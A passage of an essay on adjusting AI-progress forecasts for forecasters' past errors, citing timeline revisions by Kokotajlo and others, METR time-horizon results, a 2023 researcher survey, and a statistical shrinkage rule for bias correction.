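The strongest reason for caution about raising forecasts because earlier ones were too low is that many forecasters have already adjusted theirs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 over three months, partly because METR's time horizon was growing faster than he had assumed. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, his group moved its dates earlier again. A reader who doubled Cotra's revised forecast because her January one had been too low would have expected a time horizon of more than 200 hours by the end of the year, at least five times what METR found in November.

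Forecasters can also adjust too little. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and found that their median forecast for when machines would outperform humans had moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 still expected to wait about 30 years for a result that AI produced within two. A forecaster who has revised her forecast may therefore still underestimate the pace of progress, and a reader has to examine her current method to find out.

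Kokotajlo has used past errors to correct his forecasts in the other direction, toward slower progress. In August he reasoned that if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. The right correction depends on who made the forecast and what it is about, since in the same year Todd's record was a reason to expect faster progress than he had forecast, and Kokotajlo's to expect slower progress than the scenario described.

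A standard statistical rule gives an idea of how large it should be. On a log scale, a forecaster's average past error should be multiplied by

*n* / (*n* + *s*²/*b*²),

where *n* is the number of independent forecasts with known results, *s* is how much her errors vary from one forecast to the next, and *b* is how much lasting bias varies from one forecaster to another. Suppose outcomes have averaged twice her forecasts, *s* is twice *b*, and her record is worth two independent cases. The rule gives one third, so a reader should multiply her next forecast by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, instead of doubling it. With 20 independent cases the multiplier would be about 1.8. Both figures assume that she still forecasts in the same way, which Todd, for one, had stopped doing by the end of 2025.
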